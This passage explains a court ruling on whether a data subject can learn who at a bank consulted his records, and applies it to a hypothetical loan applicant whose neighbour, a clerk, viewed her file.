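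In late 2013, staff at the bank looked at the customer data of a colleague who was also a customer. He learned of this, and in 2018 he asked who had looked, when and why. The bank explained that it had been checking for a conflict of interest, because somebody with his surname owed money to a customer he advised, but it refused to name the staff.

The court decided that people have a right to know when an organisation consulted their data and for what purposes. They have no general right to the names of employees who were following the organisation's instructions. An organisation has to disclose a name only if the person can't effectively exercise their rights without it, and even then it must take the employee's own rights into account.

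In the loan case, the applicant could learn that somebody at the bank opened record 2 at 13:12 on the day after the refusal, and that the stated purpose was "customer query". She wouldn't normally see the name of the clerk, her neighbour. But she knows she never contacted his branch, so the stated purpose would give her good grounds to object. Her case for getting the name would be stronger than the Finnish employee's, because the clerk was looking out of curiosity and not on the bank's instructions.

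All this depends on the bank having a log that records each read and its purpose. Pankki S already had such records, so the judgment doesn't establish that every organisation must create them. It also doesn't bind British courts, but they may take it into account when they apply the UK's version of the GDPR. If the bank refuses to name the clerk, the applicant can complain to the data protection authority, which can obtain the name and find out whether the clerk had any reason to look.
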